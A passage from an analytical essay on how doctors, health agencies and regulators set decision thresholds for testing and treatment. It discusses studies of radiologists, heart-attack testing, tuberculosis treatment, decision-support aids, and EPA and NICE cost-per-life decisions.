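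Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. They are in the same position as Doctor B, who treats everyone because she can't tell who is ill. Chan and colleagues say such radiologists have a lower diagnostic threshold, meaning a lower cutoff for how suspicious an X-ray must look. But the probability of pneumonia at which they act may be no lower than other radiologists'.

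The result depends on the near-random assignment of X-rays. If some radiologists regularly got harder X-rays, they would seem less skilled than they are. Even with random assignment, the records don't show how many patients had pneumonia, because nobody systematically checked whether the positive diagnoses were right. In the example, the less accurate radiologist would still have 40 more false positives and 10 more missed cases if 60 patients in each set had pneumonia instead of 50. But to estimate how much of the variation comes from skill, the researchers needed a model of how radiologists make a decision from an image. They say only that skill and preferences "may be partially identified" from such data.

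### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors who misjudge risk can test some patients unnecessarily while failing to test others who need it. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found both errors among emergency doctors deciding whether to test for a heart attack. The tests were cardiac catheterization, which is much like the arteriography in the study of cardiologists and family physicians, and stress testing, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder.

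In the 2021 revision of their working paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used records of 246,265 visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on two thirds of the data to predict the result of a test from information the hospital had beforehand, then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices in the remaining third. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at about $90,000 per year of life saved, but the average included a large group of patients at very low risk, and 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

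It is harder to show that doctors should have tested someone they didn't test, because the doctor may have seen something reassuring that the algorithm lacked. For example, the researchers had left electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) out of their algorithm because many patients' records didn't include one. When they added the recordings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients.

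They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients whom the algorithm rated high-risk. Over the next 30 days, these patients had serious heart problems at a rate above the threshold at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events were deaths. The researchers then compared patients who arrived at the same hour and on the same day of the week but were seen, largely by chance, by shifts of hospital staff that tested more or less often. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients with a high predicted risk, more testing reduced deaths over the following year by 35%.

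Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that for every 100 patients tested, another 61 should have been tested but weren't. A financial incentive could explain the unnecessary tests, since a doctor who profits from testing has a reason to lower her threshold, but it can't explain why she would skip high-risk patients while testing low-risk ones. A doctor who judged risk correctly and applied the same threshold to everybody would never do that.

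Different thresholds among doctors could partly explain this mixture across a hospital, with some doctors testing low-risk patients and others skipping high-risk ones. But the researchers also found signs that doctors misjudged risk. A simpler model of risk fitted the doctors' choices than fitted the test results, and doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, the typical symptom of a heart attack. The study measures the consequences of such errors, but not how much of the variation between doctors comes from thresholds and how much from skill.

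The evidence from shifts depends on the assumption that high-testing shifts differed only in how much they tested. If their staff were also better at treating heart disease, some of the benefit might come from better treatment rather than more testing. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts, which helps to rule out differences in patients but not differences in care.

### Treating tuberculosis without a positive test

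Records from tuberculosis clinics show doctors making the decision that the earlier threshold studies examined, but they offer no comparable way to separate thresholds from beliefs. In 12 studies from 13 countries, clinicians started treatment for 477 of 15,121 adults (3.2%) after a negative first test and before any culture result. Other things being equal, the odds of treatment were 23% lower after a negative Xpert than after a negative smear (95% credible interval, 4% to 38%).

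The difference could arise even if Xpert changed no one's threshold. Suppose a patient has a 20% probability of tuberculosis, and neither test gives false positives. If the smear detects 60% of cases, a negative smear leaves a probability of 9%. If Xpert detects 85%, a negative Xpert leaves less than 4%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should treat after a negative smear but not after a negative Xpert.

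Clinicians were also more likely to treat patients with HIV who were not taking antiretroviral drugs than patients without HIV. Patients with untreated HIV are more likely to have tuberculosis and suffer more if it goes untreated, so either a higher probability of disease or a lower threshold for treatment could explain the difference.

In a Ugandan series that Decroo and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians started treatment for 90 patients with HIV and a negative smear. Only 18 had a positive Xpert result, 22 had a negative one, and 50 (56%) hadn't had the test, although it was easily available. Decroo and colleagues calculated that, with the Rwandan treatment threshold of 12%, Xpert is useful up to a 28% probability of disease. The average patient's probability was 17%, so a doctor should have tested that patient before treating.

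But the untested patients may not have been average. Half of the patients without an Xpert result had signs of tuberculosis outside the lungs, compared with 17% of those who had one. Swollen lymph nodes can be one of these signs. They multiply the odds of tuberculosis by about 3.2, which would raise a 17% probability to about 40%. That is well above 28%, so a doctor could reasonably treat such a patient without a test.

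The 22 patients with a negative Xpert are more informative. A doctor using the Rwandan health workers' stated threshold of 52.5% would treat after a negative Xpert only if they had put the probability of tuberculosis at about 74% or higher before the test. Either the Ugandan clinicians' estimates were that high, or they treated at a lower probability than the Rwandans had stated. Nobody recorded those estimates, so we can't tell which.

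### Would a common threshold help?

The scan records support the main finding of the vignette studies, that doctors differ in how much risk they require before they act. Differences between patients are too small to explain the spread, although some of it may come from how doctors estimate risk. Most emergency doctors scanned at lower probabilities than Abaluck and colleagues' calculation recommends, so the records don't suggest that doctors are generally reluctant to act. None of the records include doctors' own views of the harms, so they can't show whether a doctor's threshold fits her views.

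If doctors differ only in their thresholds, a hospital could reduce the variation by giving everyone the same one. But Doctors A and B already have the same threshold, and a manager who saw only their treatment rates might order B to treat 30% of her patients, as A does. Since B can't tell who is ill, she would treat 24 healthy patients and miss 14 ill ones. If a missed illness is as bad as five needless treatments, the harm would rise from the equivalent of 80 needless treatments to 94. If B instead learned to diagnose as well as A, the harm would fall to 22.

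Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that policies that improve radiologists' skill do better than uniform guidelines. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn against encouraging doctors who test a lot to behave like those who test little. Low-testing doctors order fewer wasteful tests, but they also test fewer of the high-risk patients who would benefit.

Abaluck and colleagues simulated both kinds of reform for lung scans. In their sample, scanning had a net benefit of $13.5 million. Raising every threshold below 6.2% to that level would halve the number of scans and increase the net benefit to $21.4 million. If doctors kept their thresholds but weighed the recorded risk factors correctly, the net benefit would rise to $41.6 million, even when the researchers tested the weights on data they hadn't used to estimate them. The gain from raising thresholds depends on the rate of false alarms, and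 would be only about $0.1 million if scans never gave any.

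## Why do thresholds depart from stated harms and benefits, and does instruction help?

The Rwandan health workers who would treat tuberculosis at a probability of 52.5% also gave estimates of harm and benefit that implied a threshold of 11.9%. The remedy depends on the reason for this gap. If the researchers' calculation left out real harms, the researchers should correct it, and the health workers' threshold may already be right. If the health workers can't combine several numbers, a calculator might help. If they fear blame, neither a calculator nor a course in probability is likely to change much.

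### Harms missing from the calculation

De Rooij and colleagues think the calculation might produce the thresholds that doctors actually give if it included the strain on poor health systems and the harm of missing another diagnosis. For example, a patient with a 5% probability of tuberculosis may have symptoms that fit another disease better, and the doctor should pursue that disease first.

Under the threshold formula, 52.5% is the right threshold only if a needless treatment is about 8 times as harmful as the participants' own items imply, and about 40 times as harmful as the items from the literature imply. The harms missing from the participants' items would therefore have to be about seven times as large as everything they counted, which already included regret and the cost of the drugs.

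The size of the gap is easier to judge when expressed in deaths. In the South Asian survey, leaving 100 tuberculosis patients untreated was about as bad as 60 deaths, based on published death rates and the physicians' own weights. A threshold of 52.5% would then mean that treating 100 people who don't have tuberculosis is as bad as 66 deaths. Side effects account for fewer than 4 of those 66, so overloaded clinics and missed diagnoses would have to account for the rest.

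Missed diagnoses of other diseases can hardly explain even the smaller gap, which was among the South Asian physicians. Their median estimates implied a threshold of 2.2%, while their ratings implied 25%. To explain that difference, missed diagnoses would have to add harm equivalent to about 22 deaths per 100 needless treatments. If half of the people treated needlessly had another dangerous disease, the delay in treating it would have to kill about 43% of them. Besides, a doctor can keep looking for other diseases after starting tuberculosis drugs.

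Overloaded clinics could matter more if treatment is so scarce that treating one patient means not treating another. Suppose a clinic has drugs for 100 patients and 300 people who may have tuberculosis. It should treat the 100 with the highest probabilities of disease, and if the hundredth has a probability of 50%, that is the clinic's threshold. A doctor there would be right to turn away a patient at 40%, even though the drugs would do that patient far more good than harm. This is probably the strongest argument for a high threshold, but the researchers asked about the harms and costs of treating a patient, and nothing in the answers suggests that the participants were thinking of a shortage.

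The strain also depends on how common the disease is. At a threshold of 2.6%, Van den Ende and colleagues would have treated all 300 patients in their Rwandan cohort. When they repeated the calculation for populations where tuberculosis is rarer, the same threshold still gave the least total harm, and the number of patients treated fell considerably.

Doctors may also overestimate how many more patients they would treat if they lowered their thresholds. Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi (2010), in *Why are clinicians reluctant to apply threshold theory?*, report that doctors in their training courses feared that halving the threshold would double the number of patients treated. It wouldn't if tests are accurate, because most patients then end up with a probability close to 0% or 100%. The researchers asked 41 workshop participants and tutors, all but one of them doctors, to draw the distribution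 of probabilities after testing. Only 2 drew it with peaks at both ends, although all 41 had recently reviewed the theory.

But this misconception does not explain the tuberculosis results well. Smear tests miss many cases, so a patient with a negative smear may well have an intermediate probability of disease. In the Rwandan cohort, every patient's probability was above 2.6%, so doctors who expected a low threshold to mean many more treatments were right about that group.

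### Harm a doctor causes

A doctor may feel worse about a death from a drug she prescribed than about a death from a disease she left untreated. If she gives more weight to harm she causes than to harm she allows, her threshold for treatment will be higher than one calculated from deaths and illness alone.

Doctors seem to treat harm they have caused differently from other harm. Casarett, Stocking and Siegler (1999), in *Would Physicians Override a Do-Not-Resuscitate Order When a Cardiac Arrest Is Iatrogenic?*, surveyed 285 physicians about patients who had agreed to such an order. 8% of the physicians said they would certainly try to revive the patient anyway if the patient's own illness had stopped the heart, compared with 29% if a complication of treatment had caused the arrest and 69% if the physician's own mistake had. But these answers concern what a doctor owes a patient after harming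 her, and a doctor can feel that duty strongly without demanding more certainty before prescribing. The physicians may also have thought that the patient's agreement didn't cover arrests caused by treatment.

An experiment by Peter Ubel, Andrea Angott and Brian Zikmund-Fisher (2011), summarized by the blog Healthcare Economist, is evidence against the idea that doctors are especially afraid of causing harm. The researchers asked doctors to choose between two treatments, one with a higher death rate and the other with worse side effects. In a colon cancer scenario, 37.8% of doctors chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient. In an avian influenza scenario, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%. Doctors were more willing to accept side effects for a patient than for themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were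 especially afraid of causing harm.

The tuberculosis surveys also suggest that this explanation is too weak. Sreeramareddy and colleagues found that regret lowered the South Asian physicians' calculated threshold, because they regretted deaths from withheld treatment more than deaths from needless treatment. The physicians' regret over needless treatment made a death from it three times as bad. If we count only that regret and triple all the harm of needless treatment, including illness, the threshold calculated from their median estimates rises from 2.2% to only 6.4%, still far below the rated 25%. In Rwanda, the 11.9% already includes regret, so regret can explain the remaining gap only if the participants greatly understated it.

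Doctors might also have a limit on how many mistakes they can tolerate, whatever the benefits. If a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 2.7% probability of tuberculosis, about 97 of them will take the drugs unnecessarily. She may agree that this does less harm than leaving three patients untreated and still refuse to do it. Theorists call the amount of regret a person can tolerate "acceptable regret", and de Rooij and colleagues report that thresholds near 3% would exceed it for tuberculosis doctors. This explanation fits what the doctors said, but it doesn't make their thresholds consistent with their stated harms, because the limit spares the doctor regret at the patients' expense.

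Regret is the most popular alternative to expected utility in this field. In *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024) found it in 24 of the 68 articles that named a theory. But they excluded articles based only on expected utility, so the count doesn't show how often regret is used compared with expected utility.

In the simplest regret model, a person acts on her rated threshold. A dual-process model combines intuition with calculation:

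T = T₀ · [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) · (H₁/H₂) · (1 − B₁/H₁)]

T₀ is the ordinary threshold, calculated from published benefits and harms, and H₂ is the published harm. B₁ and H₁ are the doctor's ratings of how much she would regret withholding treatment and giving it needlessly, respectively. The number γ runs from 0 (pure calculation) to 1 (pure intuition). Her threshold is higher than T₀ if she would regret needless treatment more than withholding treatment, and lower if the reverse is true.

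### Putting the numbers together

Perhaps doctors know roughly how dangerous the disease and the drugs are but can't turn this knowledge into a threshold. The clinicians in *Weighing harm in therapeutic decisions of smear-negative pulmonary tuberculosis* estimated the probabilities accurately, but the researchers concluded that the clinicians failed to use them in their decisions. De Rooij and colleagues interpret the Rwandan results similarly, because the participants' estimates were close to the published ones.

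Clinicians might go wrong by comparing only the worst outcome of each error. Untreated tuberculosis can kill, and so can the drugs, so a doctor who ignores how often each happens will consider the two errors equally bad and set her threshold at 50%. To reach 3%, she has to consider that the disease kills more than half of untreated patients and the drugs kill fewer than one in a hundred. If she allows for this difference, but not enough, she will end up in between, as the clinicians with rated thresholds of 25% and 33% did. Jacobs and colleagues saw some of their students make much the same mistake.

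But a doctor might answer 50% without thinking about harms, because she treats any condition that is more likely than not. A researcher could learn more by doing the arithmetic for doctors and asking whether they accept the result.

### Forty-one participants who were given the calculation

In their 2014 study of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia, Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants six vignettes, three for each disease. Each disease had a base case, a version in which treatment had less benefit relative to its harm (and so a higher threshold), and a version in which it had more. The researchers randomised the order of the vignettes. Of the participants, 29 said they understood the formal principles of decision analysis.

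The instructions before the base case gave the published benefits and harms, and the probability above which the doctor should treat. The probability of embolism was always 50%, but in the leukaemia vignettes participants had to judge the probability of relapse from a description of the patient, because specialists rarely put a number on it in practice.

Treatment had the higher expected utility in all six vignettes, but participants withheld it in 78 of 246 decisions. The table shows how many participants chose treatment in each vignette and how many made the choice that each alternative model predicted from their ratings. The last column gives the threshold implied by the median ratings.

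| Vignette | Treated, as expected utility recommends | Fitted their rated threshold | Fitted the dual-process threshold | Median rated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, base case | 98% | 93% | 98% | 24% |
| Embolism, high threshold | 39% | 76% | 73% | 51% |
| Embolism, low threshold | 100% | 90% | 73% | 16% |
| Leukaemia, base case | 66% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 20% | 61% | 98% | 67% |
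| Leukaemia, low threshold | 88% | 56% | 80% | 34% |

Participants withheld treatment 61% of the time in the high-threshold embolism case and 80% of the time in the leukaemia case. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that arithmetic mistakes can't explain these choices, since the participants had the figures and the rule. The ratings support this conclusion. In the high-threshold embolism case, the median participant thought the two errors were about equally bad, so at a probability of 50% the decision was nearly a toss-up. The participants seem to have weighed the harms differently from the researchers and acted accordingly.

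However, the participants may have had to work out the new threshold themselves. The instruction with the explicit probability came before the base case, and the high-threshold version changed the benefits and harms. A participant who remembered the general rule but didn't calculate the new threshold could have withheld treatment because the drug now looked more dangerous. The leukaemia result is even weaker, because 25 of the 41 had never treated the disease and some may have thought a relapse improbable.

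The study also can't show that doctors lean towards withholding treatment. Expected utility favoured treatment in every case, so doctors could depart from it only by withholding treatment. A fair test would include cases where expected utility favours withholding.

Across all six vignettes, expected utility matched 68% of decisions, the rated thresholds 76% and the dual-process thresholds 85%. Much of the dual-process model's lead comes from the high-threshold leukaemia vignette, where it matched 40 of 41 decisions and expected utility matched 8. Without that vignette, the three scores are 78%, 79% and 82%. With so few participants, differences of this size are weak evidence for any of the models.

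The article's comparison of the models also seems to contain a misprint. It gives the dual-process model an odds ratio of 1.75 against expected utility (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 2.61 against the regret model (1.11 to 2.77). An odds ratio normally lies at the geometric mean of the ends of its interval, which is 2.61 for the first interval and 1.75 for the second, so each odds ratio is apparently printed with the other's interval. The regret model's odds ratio against expected utility was 1.49, and 1.49 × 1.75 is about 2.61, so the dual-process model's odds ratio against expected utility is probably 2.61.

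In the base embolism case, the ratio of rated benefit to rated harm ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, which implies thresholds from 57% down to 2%. Yet 40 of the 41 participants made the same decision, because the probability of 50% was above nearly everyone's threshold. At a probability of 20%, participants who acted on their ratings would have split, since the median threshold was 24%. So people with very different thresholds can agree on every case they have seen and discover their disagreement only when a less probable case arrives.

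### Blame and guidelines

A doctor may also set her threshold by what will happen to her if she is wrong. Suppose she counts a needless treatment as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, which gives a threshold of 1/10, or 10%. If she expects blame for a needless treatment and counts it as 3 more units, her threshold rises to 4/13, or 31%. If she expects the same blame for a missed case too, the threshold is 4/16, or 25%. Equal blame for both errors therefore moves a threshold towards 50%, whether it started above or below.

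This fits the tuberculosis results, but so do the other explanations. The surveys didn't ask how likely the participants thought a reprimand or a lawsuit was. It also isn't obvious which error brings more blame. A patient's family might blame a doctor for a death from an unnecessary drug, or for ignoring a cough that turned out to be tuberculosis.

There is slightly more evidence about guidelines. Sreeramareddy and colleagues report that Laotian physicians in the earlier four-country survey consistently rated the badness of needless treatment at 10 on the ten-point scale, while the median for all four countries was 4.5. The survey team suspected that this was because strict national guidelines required a positive smear before treatment. A doctor who has learned that treating without proof is forbidden may rate it as a serious error whatever it does to the patient. By the time of the South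 Asian survey, most poorer countries had guidelines that provided for treating smear-negative patients, and the median rating in that survey was 3.

But guidelines can't be the only influence, because median ratings within South Asia ranged from 1 in India to 5 in Pakistan. The Laotian guidelines and ratings may also have had a common cause, such as a shortage of drugs or a strong medical tradition of waiting for proof. Surveying the same doctors before and after a guideline change would help separate these possibilities.

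### Teaching doctors better probabilities

If doctors have stable thresholds but overestimate how ill their patients are, correcting their estimates should reduce treatment. In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995) tested this in patients with sore throats, using data from an earlier controlled trial at two university student health services. Clinicians in Pennsylvania received training in judging the probability of a streptococcal infection, and those in Nebraska heard a standard lecture.

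The training led the Pennsylvania clinicians to overestimate the probability of infection much less often or less badly. But they didn't prescribe antibiotics less often. They gave them to 100 of 290 patients (34.5%) before the training and 90 of 225 (40%) afterwards. They differed from one another as much as before, and the same signs and symptoms still led them to prescribe. In Nebraska, neither the estimates nor the decisions changed much.

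Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat when she puts the probability of bacterial infection at 30% or more. She estimates 40% for a patient whose real probability is 15%, so she prescribes. After the training she correctly estimates 15%, and should stop prescribing for such patients. If she continues, either her threshold has fallen along with her estimates or she never used the estimates to decide.

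The comparison between the two periods has weaknesses. The patients who came after the training were different people and may have been sicker. Chance could easily produce a rise from 34.5% to 40%, though it is much less likely to have hidden a large fall. Poses and colleagues also planned this analysis after the trial was over. The clinicians learned to estimate probabilities, but the training did not explicitly aim to teach them how probable an infection should be before they prescribe. A course that covered both might have had more effect.

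Other evidence on whether estimates drive decisions is mixed. The sore throat decisions that De Alencastro and colleagues collected suggest that estimates matter a little, and clinicians in the telehealth study of influenza often changed their decisions when they learned more about a patient. But the telehealth clinicians were reading vignettes and had new information about each patient, while the clinicians in Pennsylvania had to apply a general lesson to real patients.

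The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, reports that doctors who saw a positive result from a colorectal cancer screening test put the probability of cancer anywhere from 1% to 99%. Medical students who learn the formula for such problems have mostly forgotten it a few weeks after the exam. Gigerenzer recommends teaching probability by counting people instead of using percentages. For instance, if 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and 9 of them test positive along with about 50 of the 990 healthy people, then 9 of the 59 people with positive results are ill, or about 15%. This method can correct a doctor's estimate, but the sore throat study suggests that her decisions may not change.

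Instruction in decision analysis has not had a clear effect either. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that participants responded similarly to changes in benefit and harm whether or not they had experience with decision analysis. That comparison covers only 41 people, and those who had studied the subject had chosen to do so or trained at places that teach it. Sreeramareddy and colleagues call for studies of whether training improves medical decisions.

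### Rules that appear when a doctor orders a scan

A hospital can show doctors a rule when they make a decision instead of teaching it to them beforehand. Medical Xpress' *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017) describes a computer aid of this kind for suspected pulmonary embolism, studied by researchers from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. When a doctor orders a CT scan, the aid uses the patient's Wells score, which adds points for signs of a clot, such as a fast pulse. If the score is 4 or less, the aid suggests a D-dimer blood test first, because such patients are very unlikely to have a clot if the test is normal. The rule sets a common cutoff for going straight to a scan, though it doesn't mention a probability.

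Prevedello, Raja and colleagues (2013), in *Does Clinical Decision Support Reduce Unwarranted Variation in Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiogram?*, measured whether such an aid brings doctors closer together. They compared the 18 months before and after an academic hospital introduced one in its emergency department:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,542 | 1,349 |
| Scans per 1,000 visits | 26.5 | 24.3 |
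| Scans that found a clot | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Lowest and highest share for individual doctors | 2.6% and 20.5% | 0% and 38.1% |

On average, the aid seems to have helped. By these figures, the doctors found about 142 clots before the aid and about 170 after it, with fewer scans. Raising their thresholds alone should have led them to find fewer clots, so they probably also became better at choosing whom to scan. Without a comparison hospital, we can't rule out that more patients with clots came in during the second period.

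The differences between doctors grew, however. Prevedello and colleagues found significant differences between doctors after the aid's introduction, even after accounting for patients' characteristics. This is better evidence than the range, which depends on the two most extreme doctors, since a doctor who orders few scans can find no clots by chance. They suspect that some doctors accepted the aid's advice more than others did. If two doctors both find clots in 9% of their scans and only one starts following the advice, the average improves but a gap opens between them. Of the 25 physicians whose own results they compared over time, only 3 changed significantly, and all 3 found clots in a larger share of their scans.

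Doctors can usually override such advice. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports two years of data on hospitalized patients at Mass General Brigham, where 18.3% of scans found a clot when doctors followed the aid and 14.2% when they overrode it. The scans ordered against its advice still weren't obviously wasteful, since Abaluck and colleagues calculated that a scan in an emergency department is worthwhile if the chance of a positive result is above 6.2%. Some of the doctors may have had good reasons that the score left out, but an average of 14.2% could also include many scans with almost no chance of finding anything.

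It is hard to say how well such aids work in general. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, an editorial in a hospital medicine journal, discusses Deblois and colleagues' systematic review of 17 studies that tested ways to reduce CT scans for embolism. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results.

Hospitals can also make doctors answer for their choices. According to AuntMinnie's *Feedback helps docs adhere to CT imaging guidelines*, doctors followed imaging guidelines more closely when they received a personal report every three months in addition to a computer aid. Ali Raja, one of the researchers, said of the doctors, "I want them to know that we're watching". He also thinks that doctors are competitive and dislike being out of line with their colleagues. This is some evidence for the explanation based on blame, which predicts that scrutiny affects medical decisions.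 But it shows only a change in behavior. Doctors who comply because they are being monitored may not have changed their view of how much risk justifies a scan, and they may go back to acting on that view when the reports stop.

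## Do regulators and jurors show the same pattern?

Clinicians often decide alone and within minutes, while regulators have months or years, written procedures, and the help of scientists, economists and lawyers, and courts can overturn their decisions. These differences could bring regulators' thresholds closer together and make them fit the harms better. But the law also limits what regulators may consider, so they can have lawful reasons to treat similar risks differently.

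### How large a danger is, and how sure we are of it

A doctor's decision threshold is how sure she must be that a disease is present before she acts. Most regulatory thresholds, by contrast, limit the size of a risk. Suppose one chemical is known to give cancer to 1 in 10,000 people exposed to it. Another has only a 10% chance of causing cancer in humans, but if it does, it gives cancer to 1 in 1,000. Both carry an expected risk of 1 in 10,000. An agency that insists on proof of danger would restrict only the first chemical, while an agency that assumes the worst would restrict the second before the first.

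US agencies have tended to assume the worst when they estimate cancer risks. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) cites the example of saccharin, a sweetener. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that it caused up to 1,200 cancer deaths a year, and said that the true number lay between zero and 1,200. When an agency compares such an estimate with a limit, it is deciding both how many deaths and how much doubt to tolerate, and an outsider can't easily separate the two decisions.

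### Cancer risks in 132 decisions

Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 decisions by US federal agencies about substances that may cause cancer. They took the agencies' own estimates of the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and, where available, of the number of cancers in the whole exposed population. They found a level of individual risk above which agencies always acted and another below which they almost never did. Both levels were lower for risks that threatened more people:

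| | Small population | Entire US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies almost never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The number of people exposed is a good reason for thresholds to differ. A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 to each of 230 million Americans means 230 expected cancers, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 to each of 1,000 people living near a factory means 0.1 expected cancers.

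Agencies acted on risks between the two levels if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not. Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. But they set the two levels after seeing the decisions, and the levels are far apart. The higher level is 40 times the lower one for small populations and 300 times for the whole country. The cost rule is based on only 23 chemicals, and almost all the decisions used to set the levels date from the Reagan administration.

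The lower level had also moved. Before 1980, officials generally ignored risks below 1 in 1,000,000, however many people were exposed. By the mid-1980s, they ignored risks of up to 1 in 10,000 if few people were exposed.

Published standards can't explain whatever consistency regulators showed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had suggested ranges for negligible risks but had no explicit standard. In 1987 the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined three cases of risk regulation by the FDA and the workplace safety agency OSHA, and found the basis for the decisions unclear in all three. Even a clear law did not determine the FDA's decisions. A 1958 law said that no food additive that causes cancer could count as safe, but in 11 decisions between 1980 and 1985 about substances that get into food indirectly, the FDA did not require anyone to reduce the existing risk.

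### The EPA's price for preventing a cancer

If an agency weighs costs against lives, its decisions imply a price, the most it will make others pay to prevent one cancer. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, inferred this price from EPA decisions on 245 uses of pesticides, 39 asbestos products and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. Their method resembles the curve-fitting that researchers have used to infer doctors' thresholds. For asbestos, the EPA should ban a product if

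a · M + b · C > 0,

where M is the number of cancers a ban would prevent, C is its cost in millions of dollars, and b is negative. The threshold for C/M is −a/b. The fitted values were a = 4.85 and b = −0.099, which gives about $49 million per cancer.

This single price fits the asbestos decisions well. Of the 31 products with cost estimates, it correctly sorts 27 into banned and not banned. But the EPA's prices differed greatly between programmes, and between groups of people within one programme:

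| Decisions | What the law said about costs | Implied price per cancer prevented (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Weigh them | $49 million |
| Pesticides, risk to workers who apply them | Weigh them | $52 million |
| Pesticides, risk to people who eat the food | Weigh them | Under $0.1 million |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | Ignore them | $15 million |
| Air pollutants, after the ruling | Ignore them until the risk is acceptable | Over $200 million |

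Differences in law explain little of this before 1987. The EPA was supposed to ignore cost when it regulated air pollutants, yet it set a lower price on preventing a cancer in that programme than in the two where it was supposed to weigh costs.

The law also doesn't explain why officials gave a cancer in a farm worker over 500 times as much weight as one in a consumer. The median lifetime risk was 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 100 million for consumers, and it is reasonable to give more weight to risks concentrated on a few people. However, some workers may already have received higher pay for the danger. The officials may also have distrusted the estimates for consumers. One estimate attributed 200 cancers a year to macadamia nuts sprayed with a fungicide, assuming that the nuts carried the maximum legal residue when people ate them. If officials thought such estimates were a hundred times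 too high, the price they put on preventing each real cancer could have been as much as $10 million. The glaucoma specialists' decisions were ambiguous in the same way.

According to Travis and colleagues, guidelines the EPA published in 1983 suggested that regulation was warranted if it cost no more than $1.5 million per life saved. The price in the asbestos decisions, $49 million, was about 25 times higher even after adjusting for inflation. The EPA was thus more willing to act than its guidelines suggested, while the tuberculosis clinicians were less willing to act than their own estimates implied. The guidelines didn't forbid more expensive rules, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a doctor's contradictory answers. But Van Houtven and Cropper also found $49 million hard to justify, since workers in risky jobs accepted extra pay that implied a value of about $5 million per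 life.

A federal appeals court told the EPA to disregard the cost of controlling air pollutants until the risk had fallen to an "acceptable" level. The EPA then behaved as if that level were fixed at a risk of 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person. It had proposed that figure in 1988 but, according to Van Houtven and Cropper, never officially declared it.

In 1984, for example, the EPA estimated that radioactive emissions from plants that process phosphorus put the most exposed person at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and caused 0.058 cancers a year in total. It declined to act because controls would have cost over $80 million per cancer prevented. In 1989, it estimated a lower individual risk, about 6 in 10,000, but chose controls that reduced it to exactly 1 in 10,000. These cost about $50 million per cancer prevented, still more than three times the price it had usually accepted before the ruling.

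Among the sources Van Houtven and Cropper list, the highest risk that the EPA's choices left anyone facing was 13 in 10,000 before the ruling and 3 in 10,000 after it. The limit therefore seems to have narrowed the range of risks people faced, though the sources before and after the ruling were mostly different. It also widened the range of costs the EPA would accept to prevent a cancer. Below a risk of 1 in 10,000, the agency still accepted a cost of about $15 million per cancer prevented, while above that risk it no longer seemed to consider cost.

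Court review did not make the EPA's programmes more consistent either. Another appeals court overturned the asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had given too little weight to costs. That court was enforcing a law that required the EPA to consider costs, while the first was enforcing a law that restricted their use, so enforcing both laws strictly would push the EPA's prices further apart.

The EPA was less likely to ban a pesticide use when it had no estimate of the cancer risk to consumers than when it had an estimate of almost no risk. The missing estimate reduced the chance of a ban by as much as an extra $17 million a year in costs to farmers and other producers would have. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that the burden of proof fell on the EPA. Another possibility is that scientists hadn't produced an estimate because they saw little reason to suspect a danger.

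### NICE's stated and actual price for health

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. For many years, its published policy was to normally accept treatments costing up to £20,000 per QALY, look for further reasons to fund those costing between £20,000 and £30,000, and require an increasingly strong case above that. The reasons could include how certain the cost estimate was, how innovative the treatment was, and whether it prolonged life for dying patients.

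Devlin and Parkin (2004), in *Does NICE have a cost-effectiveness threshold*, inferred a threshold somewhat above the stated range. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, used a much larger set of decisions, from 229 appraisals published by the end of 2011. They split each appraisal into separate decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients, and fitted a logistic curve to the 510 decisions with usable cost estimates. On that curve, the chance of rejection was 25% at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of decisions. A group of drug companies funded the study.

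NICE may have followed its own rules even with a midpoint of £40,000, because the rules allow exceptions. Dakin and colleagues accept that considerations they couldn't measure may have justified some of the expensive approvals. When an appraisal contained several cost estimates, they also had to choose which one had driven the decision. Still, a company that relied on the published range would have underestimated its chances at £40,000.

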